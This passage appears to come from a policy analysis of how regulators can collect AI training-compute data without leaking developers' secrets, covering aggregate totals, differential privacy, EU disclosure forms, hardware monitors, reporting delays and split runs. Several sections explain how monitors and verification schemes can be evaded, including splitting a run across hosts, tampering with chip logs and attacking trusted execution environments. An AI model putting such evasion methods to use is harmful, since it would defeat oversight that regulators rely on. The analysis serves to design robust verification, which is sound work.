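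The rule also assumes that B knows only its own figures. In the handbook's example, a financial adviser to three of the four companies behind a total could subtract their figures to find the fourth. An auditor of several AI developers could do the same. If C had disclosed its 10 units in a stock market filing, B could calculate A's use exactly.

Adding small customers to a total doesn't do much to hide a large customer's figure. In another of the handbook's examples, one mining company accounts for 99 percent of a region's sales and 50 tiny ones share the rest, so the regional total is very close to the large company's own figure. A data center with one leading AI developer and hundreds of small customers would have the same problem.

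If a total covers only two developers, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's, which is why agencies normally require at least three contributors. Some of the largest AI sites would fail this test. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a total for the site would have been Anthropic's own figure. Withholding one site's figure isn't always enough either. The handbook describes an industry with production of €56,600 million, of which two branches account for €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Anyone can subtract these to get the third branch's confidential figure of €998 million, so the agency has to withhold a second branch as well. A regulator that published a national total and the figures for every site but one would reveal the missing figure in the same way.

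A regulator also loses a lot of information by accepting totals. A total of 100 units could come from one run of 100 or ten runs of 10, and most rules apply to single runs. If a small site's total is below a rule's threshold, no run there can have crossed it. A large site's total may be above the threshold only because many smaller runs add up, so it doesn't show whether any single run crossed it.

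### Successive reports

Publishing totals regularly makes differencing easier. Suppose developer D moves into the facility and uses 25 units, raising the next month's total from 100 to 125. Both totals pass the p-percent rule at p = 15, but anyone who knows that D arrived can subtract one from the other to get D's 25 units. If A then finishes its run and leaves, the total falls to 65, which also passes the rule but reveals A's 60 units.

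The other customers' use also changes from month to month. If it typically varies by five units, an observer's estimate for D might be off by a fifth, but the estimate for A by only about 8 percent. The largest runs are the easiest to estimate, although their developers usually have the most to hide. The change in the total also shows roughly when a run started or ended, and outsiders often know which customer was responsible because companies announce large rental deals.

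### Adding noise

An agency can also add a random number to a total before publishing it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, sets a standard for how much randomness is enough. For every possible published result, it requires that:

probability of the result with a developer's run ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the run as without it, which limits how much a rival can learn about whether the run took place.

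One common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 / ε times the largest amount one developer could contribute, or about 1.4 times that amount at ε = 1. If the largest amount is A's run of 60 units, the standard deviation is about 85, and the agency could easily publish 20 or 180 instead of the true total of 100. Noise of this size hardly matters in a total for thousands of similar companies, but it makes a total for three developers almost useless.

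The published total hides violations equally well. Suppose the law limits each run to 50 units, which A's run exceeds. An inspector who initially put the chance of A's run at 10 percent could raise that estimate to at most 23 percent after seeing the total, even if they knew exactly what B and C had used. If the inspector accepted a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would detect such a run only about 14 percent of the time.

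Noise large enough to hide ordinary runs would still expose a run ten times larger. That might suit a treaty whose limit is far above anything developers are doing now. However, most rules about computation apply to the largest current runs, which are the ones the noise has to hide.

Repeated reports weaken the protection. If A's use is steady and the agency draws new noise each month, a rival who averages 12 reports can reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 0.4 times A's monthly use. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, the agency would have to add 12 times as much noise to each report. It could keep exact figures for enforcement and publish only the noisy ones, but someone could leak or steal the exact figures.

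### Ranges in the European Union's forms

Assuming 20 tokens per parameter, a tenfold range of computation, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, implies only about a threefold range of parameters, from 290 to 910 billion. A rival who isn't sure of the ratio would have to consider a wider range of parameters. An inspector enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP doesn't need the exact total, because the reported range starts at the limit.

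The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* gives different readers different levels of detail. It is part of a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can request figures with one or two significant digits, while national authorities can request rougher versions of most of them. Companies that build products on the model receive the least, but they don't have to ask for it. The table shows what Meta might have entered for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a year before the form:

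| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.1 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training computation | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Not included |
| Training text | 1.6 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not included |
| Training time | 80 days | 1–3 months | Not included |
| Training energy | 22,000 MWh | 22,000 MWh | Not included |
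| Computation to generate 100,000 tokens | 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP | 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP | Not included |

The energy figure assumes that each H100 drew its rated 700 watts, and the last row assumes two operations per parameter for each token.

The last row can reveal the parameter count that the range is meant to hide. A national authority could divide 8.1 × 10^16 operations by 100,000 tokens, then by two operations per parameter for each token, to get 405 billion, the model's exact size. Developers can choose a different benchmark task, but generating 100,000 tokens is the form's example. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation would give 37 billion active parameters, while the range for total size would be 500 billion to 1 trillion. From the two figures, the authority would learn that the model is a mixture of experts that uses between 4 and 7 percent of its parameters at a time.

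A national authority could also estimate training computation more closely from the energy figure than from the rounded entry. At 700 watts per chip, 22,000 megawatt-hours is about 31 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization, that gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 percent above Meta's figure. The authority would need to know the type of chip and whether the energy figure includes cooling. Still, the Commission presumably didn't intend an authority to get this close, and it could have found the problem by checking what can be inferred from the entries together.

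Rounding the computation could also mislead an authority. Developers report the order of magnitude on a form that doesn't explain how to round. A developer that rounded 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the nearest power of ten would enter 10^25, making its model appear to be at the legal threshold.

A separate document, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), is public and much vaguer. Developers report whether they used less than 1 billion tokens of training text, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so the middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls these "three very broad ranges" and says that the template doesn't require the exact mix of data sources. The Commission wanted to help copyright holders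 and others enforce their rights without exposing how developers select their data.

A rival learns almost nothing from the ranges. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares published summaries and finds Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all in the top range for text, along with SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Even a rival who had estimated Llama's training computation at 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP could conclude from "more than 10 trillion tokens" only that the model had fewer than about 730 billion parameters. A regulator learns equally little, and Maynard points out that nobody audits the answers.

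The template's dates may be more useful to a rival. Developers have to give the month they last collected training data and the date the model went on sale in the EU. A rival could compare these dates across several of a developer's models to work out how long the developer usually takes to turn new data into a product.

Few developers have provided even this much. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries published by January 12, 2026. Maynard later counted 11 models with summaries, from seven providers, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. This is partly because models on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

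### Monitors that report only yes or no

Some rules require only a yes-or-no answer. Rahman and Tajdari say the basic question in governing computation is whether a given GPU is being used for training. A monitor could keep its detailed readings inside the data center and send out only the answer.

Shavit's plan for checking chip logs against a training transcript would use hashes to show an inspector whether a training run had followed a rule. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The inspector would receive only hashes of the logs and the transcript, and the two sides would jointly check, without exposing the contents, that they matched. The rule could combine several conditions, such as a maximum test score for any model that had received more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning.

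Baker and colleagues would apply the same principle to network taps and power sensors. Devices vetted by both sides would compare the traffic between chips with the work the developer declared. Secured computers could also repeat part of that work and check that the declared jobs added up to the total computation estimated from power readings. The inspector would learn whether the records matched. Baker and colleagues say that predicting a job's best possible utilization and its power pattern are still unsolved problems, and errors in either prediction could look like undeclared work.

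*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents WAVE, a monitoring system that checks claims about a model's size. It takes readings from a GPU's performance counters and searches for a model that would fit them but break the claimed limit. If it finds none, the claim passes. The tests in the project's published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) use claims set at 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size, and include attempts to fool the monitor by splitting a layer's calculations into smaller pieces. The check for a minimum size is for customers who use finished models through cloud services and might want to know that they are getting the large model they paid for. None of this shows that WAVE could check a model spread over thousands of GPUs during training.

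A monitor could also report the result of a safety test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device that would hide the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Each side would see only the final result. A developer who saw the questions could train the model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

### What the answers still give away

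A single yes-or-no answer can be quite informative if it comes with a date. Suppose a rival knows when a run like Llama 3.1 405B's began, and a monitor reports the day it passes 10^25 FLOP. At a steady pace, a 78-day run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would pass that mark after about 20.5 days. The rival could then calculate the computation per day and, assuming H100s at 40 percent utilization, estimate that the developer was using about 14,000 of them. Meta used up to 16,384. An answer given only after the run had finished would not reveal this.

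Answers about individual chips can reveal just as much. If a monitor reported every minute whether each GPU was training, anyone with those reports could count the GPUs in a run and see when it started, stopped and restarted, almost as they could from a scheduling record. The monitor should therefore report only on the whole run or site, depending on what the rule covers.

Repeated yes-or-no questions can also reveal too much. Suppose an inspector knows that a run used between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and may ask whether it exceeded any given threshold. The first question, about 10^25, reduces the hundredfold range to a tenfold one. A second, at the logarithmic midpoint of the remaining range, reduces it to about threefold. After five questions, the top of the range is only about 15 percent above the bottom, so the inspector knows the computation about as well as an analyst with Meta's GPU-hours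 would. Different regulators could produce the same effect by accident. If one country asks about 10^25 FLOP and another about 10^26, anyone who sees a yes to the first and a no to the second can narrow the computation to a tenfold range.

Agreeing on the questions in advance can limit what developers reveal, but a fixed question becomes less useful over time. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for rival countries that would disclose only what they had agreed on beforehand, with confidential data never leaving the site. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, while the legal thresholds have stayed the same. Eventually every large developer will answer yes when asked whether a training run exceeds the threshold, just as nearly every recent model falls in the top range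 of the EU template. The regulator then has to ask a new question, and the answer reveals a little more.

A yes-or-no answer is also hard to check. An inspector who receives a "no" can't tell a compliant run from a broken or dishonest monitor. Many designs run the monitor in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is supposed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, doubts that the security assumptions behind these designs are acceptable. The owner of a data center has physical access to the processors and, in a treaty between rival powers, may have a government's resources to attack them.

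An operator can make its answer checkable by keeping the evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes network taps that would calculate hashes of everything entering or leaving a data center. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking, and the hashes would expose any alteration. The auditor could therefore investigate a suspicious answer without routinely receiving the data, but the operator would have to store a great deal of traffic and both sides would have to trust the facility.

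Measurement errors matter most near the limit. If a monitor estimates computation from power with a typical error of 10 percent, it can't reliably tell 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.05 × 10^25. A third answer, "too close to tell," would let the inspector ask for more detail only in those cases.

### Runs divided among several hosts

All of these methods become less useful to an inspector when a developer splits a run. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer wants to use twice that. It trains for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at one host, copies the partly trained model to another, and repeats this until it has used eight hosts. Each host can truthfully report that no job exceeded the limit.

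Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that hosts could detect compute structuring by pooling their records. They compare the practice to splitting a large bank payment into small ones to avoid a report. In their plan, each host estimates a job's total computation, speed and traffic between servers. The host labels the job "training" if the customer declares it as training or if all three estimates are above set thresholds, and "potentially training" if only some are. A second procedure adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, whether they ran one after another or ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the combined computation or speed is too high.

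To catch the pieces of a divided run, hosts have to record much smaller jobs than the law covers. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest starting at about 10^24, a hundred times lower. The recorded jobs would therefore include many runs that broke no rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together.

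Seferis and Fist would protect customers by replacing their names with identifiers. But the procedure works only if each developer has the same identifier at every host, which lets anyone with the pooled records add up that developer's computation. For a developer like Anthropic, which spreads its work over several clouds, pooling would create that total for the first time. So few companies run jobs of that size that the identifier would hardly disguise whose total it was.

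Seferis and Fist allow for hosts to send their records either to one another or to a central body. If hosts shared records with one another, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and SpaceX could all learn about the training runs of developers that rent from their competitors. A central body would keep each host's records from the others, but a single leak or theft could expose every developer's records.

The hosts could send less information, for example by reporting only a monthly total for each customer. The central body could then ask for job records when a customer's combined total passed the limit. But leading developers use much of their computation for experiments and for serving users, so nearly all of them would pass the limit without any illegal runs. The central body would soon be asking for the job records of the companies that most want to protect them.

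Secure multi-party computation might reduce the exposure. This cryptographic method lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Hosts could use it to find customers whose linked jobs exceed the limit and open only those customers' records. They would still need to agree on identifiers and on which jobs belong together, and a host that entered false figures could make the result wrong.

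Even full pooling would miss some divided runs. Researchers have experimentally trained models of up to 1 billion parameters across four separate servers while exchanging about 500 times less data than usual. Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be easy to spot at the scale of a leading model, but they concede that their method would fail if developers could train the experts of a mixture-of-experts model almost independently and combine them at the end. The hosts would then see several unconnected jobs, and inspectors would need to look inside the jobs to learn that they belonged to the same model.

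## Reporting after a delay

A regulator that needs exact figures can protect a developer by accepting them late. Auditors still get every detail eventually, and old records are usually less useful to a rival than new ones. A launch date is worthless to a rival once the launch has happened, while a good architecture may be worth copying for a year or more. But a delay of several months also lets a forbidden training run finish before the regulator hears about it.

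### How long each fact stays valuable

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a leaked training record loses its value. The closest evidence is how long rivals take to match a model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. The average gap between January and May 2026 was four months, slightly more than the three months in a similar comparison from October 2025. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best US models by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

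Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes a smaller gap. It concludes that the difference between US and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Both findings could be right, because a small lead in test scores can still take months to close.

Information about a release date stays valuable to rivals until the launch, however old it is. GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended, so a report of this that came 90 days late would still have given rivals about four months' notice. To protect a launch date, the delay has to run from the launch, not the end of training. The regulator would also need to set a final deadline, since a developer might use a model internally and never release it.

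Information about training progress probably goes out of date within weeks, as each phase replaces the last. A rival who learns in March that a run reached its long-text phase in January knows little about the run's current state. A history of abandoned runs could matter for longer because it suggests that a developer is struggling.

The scale of a training run matters until rivals match it or find that they don't need to. If the computation behind leading models doubles every six months, as Ansari reports, a run four times larger than its rivals' will be ordinary a year later. Better methods can shorten that time. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did better on many tests with less than a tenth of the computation, so a rival who copied Meta's scale at that point would have spent more than it needed to.

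Information about architecture seems to stay valuable longest. DeepSeek published the design of V3 in December 2024, and the Chinese developer Moonshot followed it closely in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, so the design was still worth copying seven months after it became public. A secret design could stay valuable for longer, unless rivals work out something similar. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining the training method, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later.

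Developers now publish fewer of these facts. In a commentary on the AI Index, Fudan University notes that developers disclose less about parameter counts and that their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. A rule that keeps a record secret until the developer publishes the same information could therefore keep it secret indefinitely.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose the quantity that a record describes doubles every *d* months. After a delay of *t* months, the developer's current level is ahead of the record by a factor of:

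2^(t/d)

The formula needs a doubling time. One candidate is the doubling time of the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, so a six-month delay gives 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The table compares this with two slower rates, the six-month doubling of training computation and the seven-month doubling that METR (2026) found in its original data for 2019 to 2025.

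| Doubling time | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

These factors compare the record with the developer that produced it, but a rival cares how the record compares with the rival's own work. If the rival is *L* months behind the developer, the record is ahead of the rival by a factor of 2^((L − t)/d). A six-month-old record is still about 1.2 times ahead of a rival seven months behind, while a rival four months behind passed the level it describes two months ago. A delay therefore protects a leading developer best against its closest competitors and may do little against those further back, including many foreign ones.

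### What the stand-in leaves out

The time horizon measures what a finished model can do, while a training record describes how the developer made it. A parameter count doesn't double every 3.6 months, and a better model doesn't necessarily make an earlier model's architecture obsolete. Under the formula, value also declines steadily, but a launch date loses its value all at once.

Even as a measure of capability, the time horizon has problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for the best current models, whose time horizons are well above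 that range.

The doubling time seems fairly robust to changes in the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A 10 percent change either way would put the factor for a six-month delay between 2.9 and 3.6.

It is more doubtful that the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If real capabilities double less often than test results do, old records stay useful for longer than the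 formula suggests.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, measures progress in points rather than doublings. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since late 2024. At that rate, they gain about seven points during a six-month delay, a little less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The pace of AI progress also changes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a summary of METR's work at Anthropic that puts recent progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to three times. A law that fixes the delay at six months could protect developers too little in a slow year and withhold records longer than necessary in a fast one. Regulators could instead review the delay every year.

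### Reports that arrive after the run

If a 60-day training run is reported with a 90-day delay, the record of the first day arrives 30 days after training ends, and the record of the last day arrives 90 days after it ends. An auditor can still establish that the run broke a rule, and the regulator can fine the developer, but neither can stop the run. They also can't easily undo it because, as Shavit points out, once a forbidden model exists, someone can copy its parameters undetected and run it on consumer hardware.

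Even a short reporting delay can let a training run exceed a legal limit before the regulator knows. If the law had set a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the Llama 3.1 405B run would have reached it after about 20 of its 78 days. The run would have been 5 percent over the limit before the regulator knew with a one-day delay, and 34 percent over with a one-week delay. With a 90-day delay, it would have finished at nearly four times the limit more than a month before the report arrived.

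Catching a run early also takes more inspections. Shavit calculates how many randomly chosen chips an inspector must check for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one used in a forbidden run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100-class chips and the run takes about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, the run would occupy nearly 4 percent of the chips for 30 days, and about 95 percent of the chips it used would have logged at least one copy of the parameters in memory. The inspector would need to check roughly 63 chips a month.

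That schedule is meant to catch the run within 30 days of its end. To catch it before it finishes, Shavit suggests looking for runs well below the limit and checking chips on a rolling basis. Looking for runs about a quarter as large raises the number of inspections from 771 to 2,980 a year. The inspector would also learn about many more lawful runs.

Auditing can tolerate a delay much better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one approach in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. For instance, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million. The operator would have to account for at least two thirds of the chip-hours to rule out such a run. Inspectors could verify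 the register months later by repeating some of the declared work. They would have to carry unexplained hours over from one period to the next, since a run could span both.

### Immediate alarms and later records

A regulator could combine the two by sending alarms at once to a small group and detailed records to auditors later. During a run, the group would learn only that the run was approaching a limit or didn't match what the developer had declared. The group would need the power to pause the run, or the early warning would be of little use.

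The threshold for an alarm depends on how quickly the group can act. At Llama's pace, a run passes half of a 10^25 FLOP limit about ten days before it reaches the limit. A group that needs ten days to investigate and decide would need the alarm at the halfway point. If it needed only two days, the threshold could be 90 percent, and fewer lawful runs would set off the alarm.

Because the date of an alarm can help someone estimate how many chips a run is using, the group that receives alarms should be small, and its members shouldn't trade on what they learn or move straight to a competitor. The monitor could send an encrypted message of the same size every day, so that someone watching the connection couldn't tell whether there had been an alarm. A missing message would mean that the monitor had failed or that somebody had switched it off.

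Delayed records must stay unaltered until the inspector reads them. Shavit's plan offers two ways to ensure this with hashes. A chip could send the hash of each log to a server that the inspector trusts and wait for an acknowledgment before continuing. This secures the evidence immediately, but the server's operator could see which chips were active. Alternatively, the chip could keep the hashes in memory that only its own control software can change, and the inspector could read them later. Nothing would leave the building early, but the owner would have months to tamper with the chip. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector could find.

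The detailed records could also arrive at different times:

| Record | When auditors receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start, end and final tests of a run | At launch, or by a fixed deadline | They can reveal the release date |
| Chip counts and running time | Six to 12 months after the run | Rivals may by then have matched the scale |
| Network flow records | Only for a specific investigation | They can reveal the architecture |

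These periods are judgments based on the cases above. Under this scheme, auditors would also discover a run split among several hosts only when they compared the detailed records, which would be too late.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it. But much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Publishing the evidence after a year or two would let others check that judgment.

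### The antitrust rule on three-month-old data

US antitrust authorities once treated three months as long enough to make some business data safe to share. They worried about collusion, because companies that know one another's current prices or wages can more easily avoid competing. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) describes a "safety zone" in which the authorities would not normally object to a survey. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, none contributing more than 25 percent of any statistic. It also had to be aggregated enough that recipients couldn't identify whose prices they were seeing. The rule began in health care, but the Federal Trade Commission applied it generally in 2014.

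The share limit protects individual figures well. In the worst case, the two largest companies each contribute 25 units to a total of 100. If one of them subtracts its own figure from the total, it learns only that the other contributed at most 75, three times the true amount. But many of the largest AI sites have too few developers to meet the limit.

The Justice Department nevertheless withdrew the rule in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed that July. The Justice Department called its old statements "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. Mekki (2023) explained in *Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks at GCR Live* that machine learning and pricing algorithms could extract value from data that companies had once considered stale. Having five participants did not guarantee safety either, as the department had recently alleged that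 at least 15 poultry processors had exchanged wage information. Mekki added that using an intermediary to collect the data could even increase the harm.

The first of these reasons applies to training records, because a delay doesn't protect them against better methods of analysis. A six-month-old power reading may mean little today, but a rival could later train a classifier on other models and use it to interpret the reading. Several old records can also reveal a habit, such as how long a developer usually spends on final tests, which would help a rival forecast the next launch.

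Sharing old data can still be legal after the withdrawal, and the department said it would judge cases individually. Mekki noted that courts look at how concentrated an industry is and how recent the information is, and added that forward-looking information should cause even more concern than current prices. Cloud hosts that directly exchanged information about their customers' planned training runs would raise both concerns, because their industry is concentrated and the plans are forward-looking.

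### The 2024 proposal to report planned runs

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to collect this kind of forward-looking information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required quarterly reports from companies with very large training runs or computing clusters. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the requirement covered any training run above 10^26 operations that a company was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the threshold for clusters as 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The bureau would have sent follow-up questions after each notification.

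A plan is more useful to rivals than a record of a past run because they still have time to respond. In the formula, a run six months in the future has a delay of minus six months. With METR's doubling time, the report would describe a level about 3.2 times the developer's current one. If a company settled its plans early enough, the bureau would learn of a run three to six months before it began, depending on when the next report was due. A leak would then give rivals that much notice plus the training time.

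Advance notice would give a regulator time to ask questions before training began, which a delayed report cannot do. But quarterly reports could miss a run that a company decided on after one report and finished before the next. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster just large enough to fall under the rule could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report and how it should collect and store the information, so it knew the design mattered. It apparently never issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. Two months later the new administration revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

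### Publishing to everyone at once

Energy markets use prompt disclosure instead of delay. A company that knows its power plant is about to shut down could profit by buying electricity before the price rises. The European Union's 2011 regulation on wholesale energy markets, known as REMIT, bans such trading and requires companies to publish inside information promptly, including planned and unplanned outages at facilities that produce, store, transmit or consume energy. Everyone then gets the news at the same time, so the plant's owner has no head start.

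The regulation could already affect AI sites. It covers supply contracts for consumers able to use more than 600 gigawatt-hours a year, and a data center that constantly draws 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. The operator of a large European site might have to announce a planned shutdown if it were likely to move electricity prices significantly. Rivals would learn that training at the site would stop, but not which developer was training there.

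Publishing information about training runs to everyone at once would help most where the harm comes from one party knowing first. If developers had to announce the start of each very large run, a company hosting the run couldn't use private knowledge of it to time its own launch, and its employees couldn't bet on that knowledge. Smaller developers that don't own data centers would get the same information as Google or Microsoft. Anthropic did something similar when it announced the delay to its next pre-training run.

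But publication also gives every rival and foreign government information that only the host had before. Publishing the start date of a run whose existence is already widely suspected is a reasonable trade, but publishing an architecture is a poor one because the developer permanently loses the secret.

REMIT allows a company to postpone publication to protect its legitimate interests if it keeps the information confidential, doesn't mislead the public and doesn't trade on it. An AI rule could similarly let hosts keep a developer's launch date secret as long as they didn't base pricing or product decisions on it. That condition would be much harder to enforce than REMIT's ban on trading, because energy regulators can examine a record of every trade.
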